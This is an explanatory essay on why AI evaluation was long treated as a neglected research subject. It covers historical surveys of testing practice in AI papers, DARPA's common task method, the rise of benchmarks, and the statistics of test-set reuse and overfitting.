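# Why AI evaluation was long neglected as a research subject, and what changes when it becomes a science

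## What is AI evaluation, and who says it was neglected?

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system does, how well and how reliably it does it, and what one can conclude from the results. Companies evaluate a model before they release it, and customers evaluate it before they rely on it. Researchers use evaluation to learn whether a new method beats an old one. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) defines it as measuring and anticipating AI systems' behavior and effects on society to inform decisions about their use.

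The vocabulary of AI evaluation is still unsettled. Burden and colleagues point out that a regulator and a business may both use the term "capability evaluations", but the regulator wants to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while the business wants to know whether it can take over a job. In 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was still asking the public how to define the testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI.

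People have tested AI programs for decades. But in work that began as a 2014 lecture, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and later also in Cambridge, suggested that AI researchers had never treated evaluation as a subject in its own right. A small example is enough to introduce the concepts needed to judge his suggestion.

### From a score to a conclusion

Suppose a company wants to know whether its language model can do arithmetic. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. An employee writes 200 sums and gives the model one point for each exactly correct answer. The model scores 170 points, or 85%, and the company concludes that it is good at arithmetic.

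The example has a system, a set of tasks, a scoring rule, a score and a conclusion. Most of the difficulty is in getting from the score to the conclusion. *Reality Check (2025)* distinguishes measurement, which produces the result, from evaluation, which puts the result in context so that someone can interpret it.

The 200 sums are a test set if the company has kept them out of the model's training and uses them only to estimate its performance. If the sums were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case the 85% doesn't indicate how well it will do on new sums. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a risk for any test on the public internet. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In 2026, NIST began a programme that scores models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains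 that this should give more objective results than public tests do.

If the company now tests rival models on the same 200 sums with the same scoring rule, it has a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Keeping the conditions constant lets the company attribute differences in score to the models, but it does not show that the sums were well chosen.

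An evaluation can report an observation, such as "the model scored 85% on these sums", or make a claim about a construct, such as "the model is good at arithmetic". A construct is an unobservable property that the test is supposed to measure. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a specified job, so its conclusions need not go far beyond the observed results. Ability-oriented evaluation requires constructs because it tries to measure a general capacity, one that should predict performance on tasks nobody has tried yet.

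Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose that 180 of the sums used numbers of one or two digits and 20 used longer ones, and that the model got 168 of the short sums right but only 2 of the long ones. Its 85% overall then combines 93% on short sums with 10% on long ones. In an accounts department where half the sums are long, the same model would get about 52% right. The score is evidence that the model can usually handle short sums, but it doesn't support the conclusion the company drew. The test doesn't match its task class, which is the full set of tasks it should represent and how often each occurs. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, in a chapter for the OECD, listed 18 such points for judging a test, including whether its coverage is biased or representative, and had four raters apply them to 36 existing tests and competitions.

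Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that scores 85% on 200 sums today might score 83% on the same sums tomorrow. A new set of 200 similar sums would also change the score. By the standard formula for a proportion, a score of 85% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The model's long-run rate could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 80% to 90%, and a score of 87% from another model does not show that the other model is better. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, recommend explicit statistical models that split the variation in scores into its sources and estimate how difficult each question is. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because a model could score exactly 85% every day for a year and still fail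 at long sums.

### Three ways to judge a system by its behaviour

If the company had bought an ordinary calculator program, it would hardly have needed the 200 sums. An engineer could read the code, check how it carries digits, and work out which sums it will get right. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this white-box evaluation, in which the evaluator infers performance by inspecting the program or analysing the algorithm. It works for noughts and crosses and has worked for draughts, where analysis can establish that a program plays perfectly. In black-box evaluation, the evaluator can only observe the system's behaviour.

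A company has little choice but to test a language model from the outside, because the model's arithmetic depends on billions of numerical settings that were produced by training rather than written by engineers. Hernández-Orallo observed a similar shift across AI as a whole. As systems combined more techniques and became less predictable, inspecting them became difficult or impossible, and black-box testing became the norm. Interpretability research tries to recover some understanding of what happens inside. Burden and colleagues exclude it from their definition of evaluation, but they grant that such understanding may help to anticipate behaviour. Without it, evaluators learn only about the cases they test, so the choice of cases matters a great deal.

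Hernández-Orallo sorts black-box evaluation into three kinds, according to whether evaluators compare a system with people, with a set of problems or with other systems.

In human discrimination, people judge the system, or compare it with other people, by watching it, questioning it or interacting with it. The approach goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) call it probably the most famous test in AI. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to keep out automated visitors, are a practical relative. A more instructive example is the BotPrize, a contest that began in 2008. Programs and people play the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004* together, and the program that the human players find most humanlike wins. The organisers switch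 off chat so that only the style of play counts, and the programs receive the scene as text messages instead of images. One objection was that the judges could not judge very carefully while trying to survive in the game. The 2014 edition therefore added a second panel, recruited online, that assessed the players from outside the game.

Problem benchmarks are by far the more common kind. Hernández-Orallo's main example is the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets for machine learning. Researchers would typically take ten or twenty data sets from it, run their own new method and a few established ones, and report which predicted best. They chose both the data sets and the competing methods themselves, often without much effort to tune the competitors. Hernández-Orallo also objects that they ran the same problems repeatedly instead of testing more problems. Running 20 problems ten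 times each takes as many runs as running 200 problems once, but yields less information. He suspects that researchers preferred repetition because it suited the usual statistical tests and was less work than preparing more problems.

In peer confrontation, systems play against each other. In the general game playing competition, held yearly from 2005, a program receives the rules of a game only when play begins and must play without human help, so its designers cannot prepare it for one particular game. But a program's results depend on its opponents, so organisers need opponents common to both years to compare this year's champion with last year's. Hernández-Orallo notes that if they keep the old entrants on, designers can build new programs that specialise in beating them. Chess partly solves the comparison problem with the Elo system, which turns results against different opponents into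 ratings on one scale.

### What Hernández-Orallo claimed

His survey lists more than thirty competitions, repositories and prizes of these kinds, so he plainly did not think AI lacked tests. In his conclusions, he writes that evaluation seems not to have been "recognised as an imperative problem or a mainstream area of research". He adds that "a more scientific theory of AI evaluation is being required for many applications", and he names CAPTCHAs, social networks and agent certification. Social networks need to detect automated accounts. To certify an agent (an AI system that acts over many steps), an assessor formally states that it meets a given requirement under given conditions.

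He hedges the claim. The same sentence allows that it is arguable whether evaluation had been a priority in the past, and the next begins "If this is the case". His introduction even says that "a lack of evaluation is no longer the problem". As evidence, he cites a count from one conference on AI and law, where the share of papers with no evaluation fell from over 60% in 1987 to 20% in 2011. He objected to the "ad-hoc procedures, bad habits and loopholes" that remained in what researchers measured and how they measured it.

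Hernández-Orallo gave the lecture at a summer school in A Coruña in September 2014, and the wording quoted here comes from the preprint as he revised it in August 2016. According to a note on its first page, the preprint is largely superseded by a journal article, Hernández-Orallo (2016), published in *Artificial Intelligence Review*. In that article's abstract, he calls evaluation crucial to the discipline's progress and promises a critique of current methods and a set of guidelines, but he does not claim that the field had neglected the subject. It seems fairest, then, to read his remark about the mainstream as a considered aside in a survey of methods, not a claim he set out to prove.

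He also gives no count that would prove his claim. He says he knows of no comprehensive analysis of how the field of AI does evaluation, and he cites eighteen earlier works on the subject, which he finds variously old, confined to one area or approach, or concerned more with experimental method than with what researchers were measuring. He mentions a series of workshops on performance metrics for intelligent systems that NIST had hosted since 2000. So a literature existed, but it looks small and scattered, which is compatible with his claim. He was also proposing a common framework for measuring the abilities of humans, animals and machines, and people tend to notice gaps that their own proposals would fill, although this doesn't make his claim wrong.

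Others have since made similar-sounding complaints. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the prevailing methods for general-purpose systems "fundamentally inadequate", and Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, call the current evaluation ecosystem "insufficient". These complaints support his historical claim only indirectly, because they are about the quality of evaluation at the time of writing, and a field can do something badly even after giving it a lot of attention.

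### Four meanings of neglect

The claim that AI neglected evaluation can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

The claim that AI evaluation was neglected can mean that researchers built and described programs without testing them. Counting the papers that report a test would settle whether this is true. Hernández-Orallo himself regarded the claim in this sense as mostly out of date.

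Researchers may also have neglected evaluation by testing badly, so that their results could not support their conclusions. The company with its 200 sums made this mistake. So do many current evaluators, if *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology (2026)* is right that evaluations often fail to state what they are testing before the testing starts. The criticism applies to automated benchmarks and to red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published early in 2026, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Showing this kind of neglect requires auditing methods rather than counting tests, since a field can run many bad tests.

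A third possibility is that careful evaluation brought little prestige. Ryan Burnell, a researcher at the Cambridge centre where Hernández-Orallo is now director of research, described the incentives in the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*. He said AI researchers get published and top leaderboards by beating the best existing score, which discourages them from looking closely at how a system performs. This is a plausible impression from an insider, but firm evidence would have to come from what journals accepted and what universities and funders rewarded.

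Finally, neglect can mean that hardly anyone studied what the tests measured. The company could draw its sums at random, keep them secret and repeat the exercise fifty times without ever asking whether "arithmetic" is one ability or several. Benchmarks raise the same question. *Evaluation Cards (2026)* cites recent interpretability research indicating that many benchmarks do not capture the single construct that people take them to measure. Governments are now studying measurement too. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the international network of AI safety institutes has renamed itself after "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". In this sense, the charge of neglect concerns the past, and one would test it by looking for researchers who studied measurement itself before governments took it up.

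Hernández-Orallo's phrase about a "mainstream area of research" fits the last two meanings best, and his remark about bad habits fits the second. These two meanings can easily diverge from the first. For example, a field could print a benchmark table in every paper and give its prizes to whoever topped it, yet have almost nobody whose job was to ask what the numbers meant.

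## Did AI researchers really leave their systems untested?

If AI researchers left their programs untested, or tested them badly, their papers should show it. Several people have gone through conference proceedings and journal volumes to check.

In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research* (1984), John McCarthy, a founder of AI and then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), complained of a "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome. He meant papers that report only that a computer has done something no computer had done before, so readers can't tell how the work advances science or helps anyone else.

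His typical case was a PhD thesis in which the student describes a general class of problems, then a program, then the program's results on some sample problems, often only one. The student may never state which class of problems the program can solve, which leaves it unclear what the results are evidence for. A reader may suspect that the student adjusted the program until it solved the example in the thesis, and can't tell whether it would solve another.

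McCarthy wanted journals to require a statement of how general each program was, with enough detail for a skilled reader to rebuild the method and try it on new cases. He thought repeating other people's experiments would suit beginning graduate students, who would enjoy finding a simple problem that a program ought to solve but doesn't. For programs that supposedly understood English, he proposed what was in effect a test set. He would give the builders an alphabetical list of the words in a certain news story and in some questions about it. He would show them the story and the questions only after they had finished the system and described its limitations.

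He thought people who worked on search had better criteria than others in AI, because they could count how many positions a game-playing program examined with and without a given technique. He also wrote that he had no information that the average quality of work in AI was lower than in other fields. He called his message an expression of opinion and gave no figures.

### The AAAI conference of 1990

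Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, classified 150 of the 160 papers from AAAI's 1990 conference by their purpose and by how their authors tried to convince the reader. He reported the results in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991).

Of the 150 papers, 89% gave at least one example, but only 42% described trials beyond a single example and only 30% demonstrated performance. A paper counted as demonstrating performance if its authors measured performance on a reasonably large sample of problems, checked how wide a range of problems their technique could handle, or compared techniques. Only four papers included a check of that range. About 17% stated a hypothesis or prediction. In 16%, the authors examined their results further, for instance with a follow-up experiment, or reported unexpected or negative results. Four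 papers included negative results.

Cohen marked leniently. He gave credit to authors who said little about how they had run their tests, and refused it only in extreme cases, such as a bare assertion that a strategy had "proved to be much more effective". But he wanted more than one test case. He called one paper's comparison of two planning strategies inconclusive because it used a single query, which took 4.75 seconds with one strategy and 0.17 seconds with the other. He also did not accept "our technique works" as a hypothesis, because almost every paper claimed this.

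Most of the 70% of papers without a demonstration still offered some support for their claims. Of all the papers, 69% contained some analysis, such as a proof about how an algorithm's running time grows, and roughly 80% contained either an analysis or a demonstration. Some had nothing to run because they only defined or studied formal models. Leaving out these 25 papers raises the share with a demonstration from 30% to about 36%, which is still low.

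Cohen was mainly interested in a split he saw in the field between model-centred and system-centred research. In the 104 model-centred papers, researchers defined formal models, proved theorems about them or designed algorithms. Any examples they gave were mostly stock puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In the 37 system-centred papers, researchers built programs with many parts for jobs too large for a single algorithm. Eight papers combined the two approaches, and one fitted neither.

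| Share of papers in which the authors | Model-centred | System-centred |
|---|---|---|
| described trials beyond an example | 33% | 59% |
| demonstrated performance | 30% | 22% |
| demonstrated performance, among those describing trials | 91% | 36% |
| analysed their model, algorithm or system | 79% | 43% |
| stated a hypothesis, probed a result, or reported an unexpected or negative one | 22% | 11% |

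(Cohen grouped the papers slightly differently for the row on analysis.) The gap between 30% and 22% could be chance, but the gap between 91% and 36% is far too large for that. In 22 system-centred papers, researchers indicated that they had run their system on several cases, but 14 of those papers did not demonstrate how it performed. The researchers may have tested these systems thoroughly without reporting the results, which a count of papers can't show. But unreported tests don't help McCarthy's reader.

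The researchers who built whole systems, the work closest to anything a customer might use, had the least evidence that their systems worked. The model-centred researchers measured more, but 76% of their papers contained only abstract examples or none, and more than half of those who ran trials ran them on abstract problems. Good results on abstract problems may not carry over to practical ones. Both groups' testing fell short, but only the system builders fit the simple picture of researchers who announce a program and don't test it.

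Cohen praised a paper by Pollack and Ringuette that illustrates what he wanted instead. They tested whether a simulated agent does better if it considers only options compatible with what it already intends to do, and they varied how fast the agent's surroundings changed. The agent always did worse with the restriction, but the gap narrowed as the surroundings changed faster, and they suggested that it might close at higher speeds. This gave other researchers a specific hypothesis to test, which a demonstration that the agent worked would not have done.

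The survey has weaknesses, most of which Cohen lists himself. One person read all the papers, and left out ten that he didn't understand or that didn't fit the scheme. Many of the codes were subjective. The hardest judgement was whether an informal discussion of a system amounted to an analysis, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have decided the same way, though Cohen asked for volunteers to check this. He also worried that labelling a paper as system-centred might affect how the reader judged the rest of it. But he had expected system builders to demonstrate performance more often than the others and found the opposite, so this bias can't have been strong enough to produce the result he expected. Cohen wasn't neutral either, as he and Adele Howe had been arguing for better evaluation since 1988. The survey also covered only one conference, which had tight page limits, so it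 can't show a trend.

### Neural networks in 1993 and 1994

Lutz Prechelt, at the University of Karlsruhe, tried to rely less on judgement by counting. For *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (1996), he examined 190 articles from four well-known journals. Nearly all of them proposed a new way for neural networks to learn, and a few compared existing ones. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal settings, and today's language models descend from them. For each article, Prechelt counted how many problems the authors had tried the algorithm on and how many known algorithms they had compared it with. He reasoned that a low count means a poor evaluation, but a high count doesn't guarantee a good one, because the authors could still have chosen irrelevant problems or measured the wrong thing.

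He also sorted the problems into three kinds. An artificial problem comes from a simple formula, such as a sine wave. A realistic one comes from a simulation of something complicated, such as a cart balancing a pole. A real one consists of observations of the world, with their noise and surprises.

Only 3% of the articles had no experiment. But 29% used neither a realistic nor a real problem, and 65% used no real problem. Only 8% gave results on more than one real problem, and none gave results on more than three. A third made no quantitative comparison with any known algorithm. Prechelt then set what he called a very modest standard, which was to test on at least two realistic or real problems and compare against at least one other algorithm, and 78% of the articles failed to meet it.

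The difference between Cohen's 30% and the 97% of these authors who ran an experiment doesn't show rapid progress, because the two numbers aren't comparable. Cohen had counted papers of every kind, while Prechelt excluded theoretical work and short notes and accepted any quantitative result on any problem as an evaluation. Prechelt's "problem" was also usually a whole data set, so an article with a single problem might still report results on hundreds of cases.

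Prechelt expected that researchers with a specialised algorithm might object that they had no other problems to test it on and no rivals to compare it with. He answered that they could vary the problem, for instance by changing the resolution of the data, and that a comparison with a general-purpose algorithm would at least show how much the specialised one gained. He also expected the objection that thorough evaluation is too much work, and replied that an algorithm is not a proper scientific contribution if too little is known about its behaviour. The missing comparisons would have mattered less if everyone had used the same problems in the same way, as speech recognition researchers could already do with their shared collections. In neural network research, two articles rarely contained directly comparable results.

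He did not double-check his counts and admits that they probably contain errors. But he left out borderline articles to avoid exaggerating, and 78% is high enough to allow for many mistakes. He found mostly bad testing rather than no testing.

### AI and law from 1987

Hernández-Orallo's figures, a fall from over 60% of papers without an evaluation to 20%, come from the main conference on AI and law, a small field whose researchers build programs for lawyers, courts and the police. The underlying work is *The significance of evaluation in AI and law*, in which Conrad and Zeleznikow (2013) examined the conference from 2000 onwards and compared it with earlier years as described by Hall and Zeleznikow (2001). The two percentages therefore probably come from separate surveys, and if the surveyors counted different things as evaluation, part of the fall is an artefact. The conference also accepted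 only 17 papers in 2013, so a single paper changes that year's share by about six percentage points. Still, these problems probably don't explain all of a fall of some 40 points.

The fall is in papers with no evaluation of any kind, and it does not measure how good the evaluations were. A follow-up survey, *The role of evaluation in AI and law* (Conrad and Zeleznikow, 2015), covered nearly 140 articles from the field's journal. According to *AI, Law and beyond* (Bex, 2024), the two surveys together found that only about 10% of the papers presenting an application evaluated how people performed with it or how usable it was in operation. Floris Bex, then president of the field's international association, thought little had changed at the 2023 conference. Of five papers there on innovative applications, two involved people in the evaluation, and only one of those tested a working system with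 its actual users. The journal did better that year, with some user evaluation or involvement in at least 30% of its articles on applications, by Bex's informal count.

Bex gives an example of what researchers miss when they leave out the users. The Dutch police have a system that picks out photographs of drivers who seem to be holding a phone, and an officer then checks each one. To protect privacy, its designers had it keep as few pictures as possible. When researchers studied the system in use, they found that unsure officers would photograph the screen with their own phones and send the photo to a colleague, which an accuracy score on stored photographs would not have revealed.

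### Was AI unusual?

McCarthy had no information about whether AI was worse than other fields. A decade later, a group at Karlsruhe that included Prechelt collected some. In *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science*, Tichy, Lukowicz and colleagues (1995) classified about 400 articles, most of them from computer science. They concentrated on articles that proposed new designs or models with claimed properties that logic alone could not prove, and measured how much of each article was devoted to experimental evaluation. They did not count illustrative examples or demonstrations whose outcome was settled in advance.

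In a random sample of computer science papers from 1993, 43% of those that needed experimental evaluation had none. The share was 55% in a leading software engineering journal. It was 15% in *Optical Engineering*, chosen as an example of an older field with many applications, and 12% in *Neural Computation*, a young journal on real and artificial neural networks.

Computer scientists often published designs without testing them, but the neural network researchers who wrote for *Neural Computation* did so about as rarely as optical engineers. The journal was only six years old, so Tichy and colleagues doubted that the youth of computer science could excuse its lack of testing. But *Neural Computation* does not represent AI well, because many of its contributors were biologists, physicists or psychologists. The sample also included no general AI conference or journal.

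Of Cohen's 37 system-centred papers, 29 (78%) demonstrated no performance, while 43% of the computer science designs in the random sample had no experimental evaluation. This is the closest available thing to a direct comparison, and it suggests that people who built AI systems tested them less often than other computer scientists did. The evidence is weak, though, because different people classified the papers by different rules. AI does not stand out on hypothesis testing. Testing a hypothesis was the main contribution of only four of the roughly 400 articles, and of three of the 75 in *Optical Engineering*.

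The Karlsruhe group also had several people classify many of the same articles, which Cohen, as the only reader, could not do. Any two readers disagreed about 20% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust Cohen's classifications. Even if a second reader had disagreed with him about one paper in five, always in the authors' favour, half of the AAAI papers would still have lacked a demonstration.

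### Where the charge holds

The charge that AI researchers did not test their programs is true of the 1990 AAAI conference, especially the papers on whole systems, and of AI and law in 1987. It is not true of the neural network journals of 1993 and 1994, and it was no longer true of AI and law by 2011. Hernández-Orallo was therefore right in 2014 to treat the charge as mostly out of date, although his evidence came from only one small field.

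The charge that AI researchers tested their systems badly is better supported than the charge that they didn't test them, and it holds for longer. *Neural Computation* is the most telling case. Judged by whether its articles reported experiments, it did almost as well as a journal could. But it was also one of the four journals Prechelt studied, and across those four, more than three quarters of the articles on algorithms did not meet a standard that Prechelt had deliberately set low. In AI and law, Conrad and Zeleznikow found a lack of tests with the people who would use a system, and this weakness was still common in 2023.

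The counts cover only one general AI conference, one family of methods and one field of application, and none tracks AI as a whole over the two decades before Hernández-Orallo's lecture. They also don't establish whether careful evaluation brought researchers any prestige, or whether anyone studied what the tests measured.

The researchers who did the counting disagreed about the remedy. Prechelt asked for public collections of benchmark problems, as did Tichy and colleagues. Cohen thought that researchers ran few experiments because they had no hypotheses to test, and that benchmarks would only give them more demonstrations of performance. He conceded that this overstated the case, since people whose system scored poorly might at least try to find out why.

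## If benchmarks ran the field, how can evaluation have been neglected?

While Cohen and Prechelt were finding out how little AI researchers tested their systems, the US government was testing its speech recognition researchers' systems twice a year and using the results to defend the researchers' budgets. Later, good scores helped researchers get their papers published, and in 2012 a single very good score led most of the field to change its methods. It is hard to see how such a field could have neglected evaluation.

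### How test scores gained their power

Shared tests are nearly as old as AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 PhD thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and that he sent his data to other researchers by post. But Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that benchmarks saw some use in the 1960s, lay dormant through the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s.

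Benchmarks became popular because of a funding crisis in language technology. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that human translators could meet the demand for translation, and that readers took longer over machine translations and understood less of them. The report, known by the committee's initials as ALPAC, virtually ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) note in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the committee also recommended funding ways to measure translation quality.

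Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, later complained in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal that speech recognition researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". The linguist Mark Liberman quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of a pioneer of the field. McCarthy made a similar complaint about AI in 1984, but Pierce's letter had more effect. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded one more speech programme in the early 1970s and then stopped for ten years.

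Jelinek's group at IBM found an answer to Pierce. From 1972 they compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, with a score that a computer could calculate. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, he applied the same idea to whole research groups. This became the common task method, in which several teams work on one task with the same data, and a neutral party regularly tests all their systems by a measure fixed in advance. The teams then meet and have to explain what they did, so that everyone can copy what worked.

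Koch and Peterson (2024) credit another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, with proposing the method in 1985. Their history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, is based largely on 45 interviews and also describes the first contest, which Wayne organised in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system. The company BBN entered a statistical model trained on recordings, an approach that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively.

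In speech recognition, at least, funding had dried up before the tests began, and the tests brought it back. Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time. Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls that evaluation "was not a thing" then. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives the opposite order, suggesting that the 1987 result helped to bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding.

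Liberman says the method lasted partly because it gave newcomers a well-defined task and the data to work on it, and because it let DARPA show steady progress for decades before there was a product. He works at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which began in 1992 with DARPA's money, so he isn't a neutral witness. But he reports that many researchers disliked the tests at first and said they felt they were back in kindergarten. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who draw on Liberman and the statistician David Donoho, think DARPA could make the method the norm in AI because it had the authority and the money.

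The method needed shared data. DARPA paid for TIMIT, a set of recordings made with Texas Instruments and MIT and first released on CD-ROM in December 1988. It has about five hours of speech, ten sentences from each of 630 people, already divided into training and test data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, note that most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments and that 92% were white. Only 26 were Black, so researchers could learn little from TIMIT about how well a system understood Black Americans.

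In machine learning, the impetus came from David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, who began collecting data sets and put them online in 1987. The collection grew into the UCI repository. Researchers liked it because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. But the change was slow, and Prechelt still found few comparable results in the neural network articles of 1993 and 1994. Koch and Peterson report that papers eventually needed a record score, rather than theoretical novelty, to get into the main machine learning conferences, though a record score wasn't always enough.

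ImageNet was a huge collection of pictures that about 49,000 online workers had labelled. In a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other kind of program by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but its builders had trained it on graphics cards, which let them give it 60 million adjustable settings instead of 10,000. Many researchers had looked down on such networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and might still not have accepted it.

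By 2014, so much in AI depended on test scores that evaluation was, by that measure, near the centre of the field. But researchers can depend on a method without knowing why it works or when it will stop working.

### Why a test set works

Suppose a program labels pictures, and its builders want to know how often it would be wrong across the population of pictures it is meant for. Statisticians call this the expected error. The builders can't observe it, so they count the mistakes on a test set, which gives the empirical error. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which the empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error. The program must not depend on the test pictures, the pictures must be independent random draws from the population, and there must be enough of them.

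An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a number that is enough. For one program and n test examples, the chance that the empirical error is off by more than e is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). With k programs, the chance that at least one of the k estimates is off by more than e can't be larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2k × exp(−2ne²). To keep this below some small probability d, the organisers of a test need about

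n = ln(2k/d) / (2e²)

examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. If they want every score to be within one percentage point of the truth (e = 0.01) with 95% probability (d = 0.05), they need about 18,400 examples for one program. For a thousand programs they need about 53,000, and for a million about 87,500. The number grows slowly because k is inside the logarithm, so that each thousandfold increase in the number of programs adds the same 34,500 examples or so.

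The formula doesn't depend on how the programs work, how many settings they have, or how their builders used the training data. DARPA could therefore compare a rule-based system with a statistical one without settling their builders' argument about how language works.

Researchers did not always use even this much theory. In February 1999, the best program on the leaderboard for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, had an error of 0.7%, and a rival of a very different type had 0.8%. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so this was about 70 mistakes against 80. If the two programs' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference was about 0.12 percentage points, which is larger than the difference, so the scores were not good evidence that either program was better. Barocas and colleagues write that machine learning researchers rarely run the statistical tests they would need to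 be confident that one model beats another.

### What happens when researchers reuse the test

The formula assumes that the builders fixed all k programs before seeing any results. In practice, researchers test a program, look at the score, change the program and test again. Barocas and colleagues quote Church's recollection that speech researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year ended up testing themselves every hour.

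DARPA's organisers reused test data almost from the start. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's documentation, 10 of the 25 sentences from each speaker in one part of the October 1987 tests had already appeared in March. The organisers wanted to demonstrate progress, so they chose sentences on which BBN's system had made errors, though nobody completed the analysis. Better results on such sentences may show only that the system's builders had fixed those particular errors, not that it had become better at recognising speech in general.

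A hypothetical example shows how much damage reusing a test can do. A test has 10,000 pictures, each with a yes-or-no answer. A cheat who knows nothing about the pictures submits 1,000 sets of random answers and sees the score of each, which is always close to 50%. The cheat reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so all 1,000 sets now do slightly better than chance on this test, and then takes a majority vote among the sets for each picture. The vote will get about 60% of the answers right, although the same procedure would do no better than chance on new pictures. If the cheat had fixed 1,000 programs before seeing any scores, the formula would have put all their scores within about 2.3 points of their true values.

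The cheat's advantage is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of tries and n is the number of test examples. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) explains that this is the worst case for a yes-or-no problem. The number of examples the organisers need therefore grows in proportion to the number of tries instead of its logarithm. To limit the cheat's advantage to one percentage point after 1,000 tries, they would need about a million examples instead of 53,000.

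Honest researchers can do the same thing by accident, a little at a time. A textbook on pattern recognition warned in 1973 that this "training on the testing data" often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new test samples. Another well-known textbook tells readers to keep the test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. According to Hardt, more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and researchers will have run many more tests than they reported.

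### The rebuilt test sets

If researchers had spent years training on the testing data, new test data should reveal it. In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested many models proposed over the years on them.

All the models did worse on the new pictures. Barocas and colleagues equate the drop with about five years of progress in image classification. But the models stayed in roughly the same order, and on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least accuracy. If reuse of the old test had caused the drop, one would expect the newest models to lose the most, because their builders had had the longest time to adapt to that test.

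Recht and his colleagues concluded that, despite all their care, the new pictures came from a slightly different population. This violates the condition that test examples are random draws from the population of interest, and a larger test set collected in the old way would not have helped. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the claim that the best programs classify images with 95% accuracy is, by itself, neither true nor false, because the number depends so much on the choice of pictures.

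Other studies found less damage from reuse than the theory allows. MNIST's makers prepared 60,000 test digits, but researchers used only 10,000 of them. Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the rest in 2019 and, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), saw no overfitting to the 10,000 already in use. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a running score on one hidden dataset and the organisers pick the winner with another that they use only once. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

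Hardt's group then tested how far a ranking carries over to different data. They built ImageNot, a data set that matches ImageNet only in size and number of categories. People had checked ImageNet's labels, but the group used captions to choose ImageNot's pictures from a web crawl and accepted many wrong labels. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each showed the same relative improvement over earlier ones.

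Several things may explain why real researchers do so much less damage than the cheat. Avrim Blum and Hardt pointed to the habit of paying attention only to new records. They designed a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin, and proved that its figure for the best program so far stays accurate. The cheat's trick would fail on such a leaderboard because it depends on seeing tiny differences between mediocre scores.

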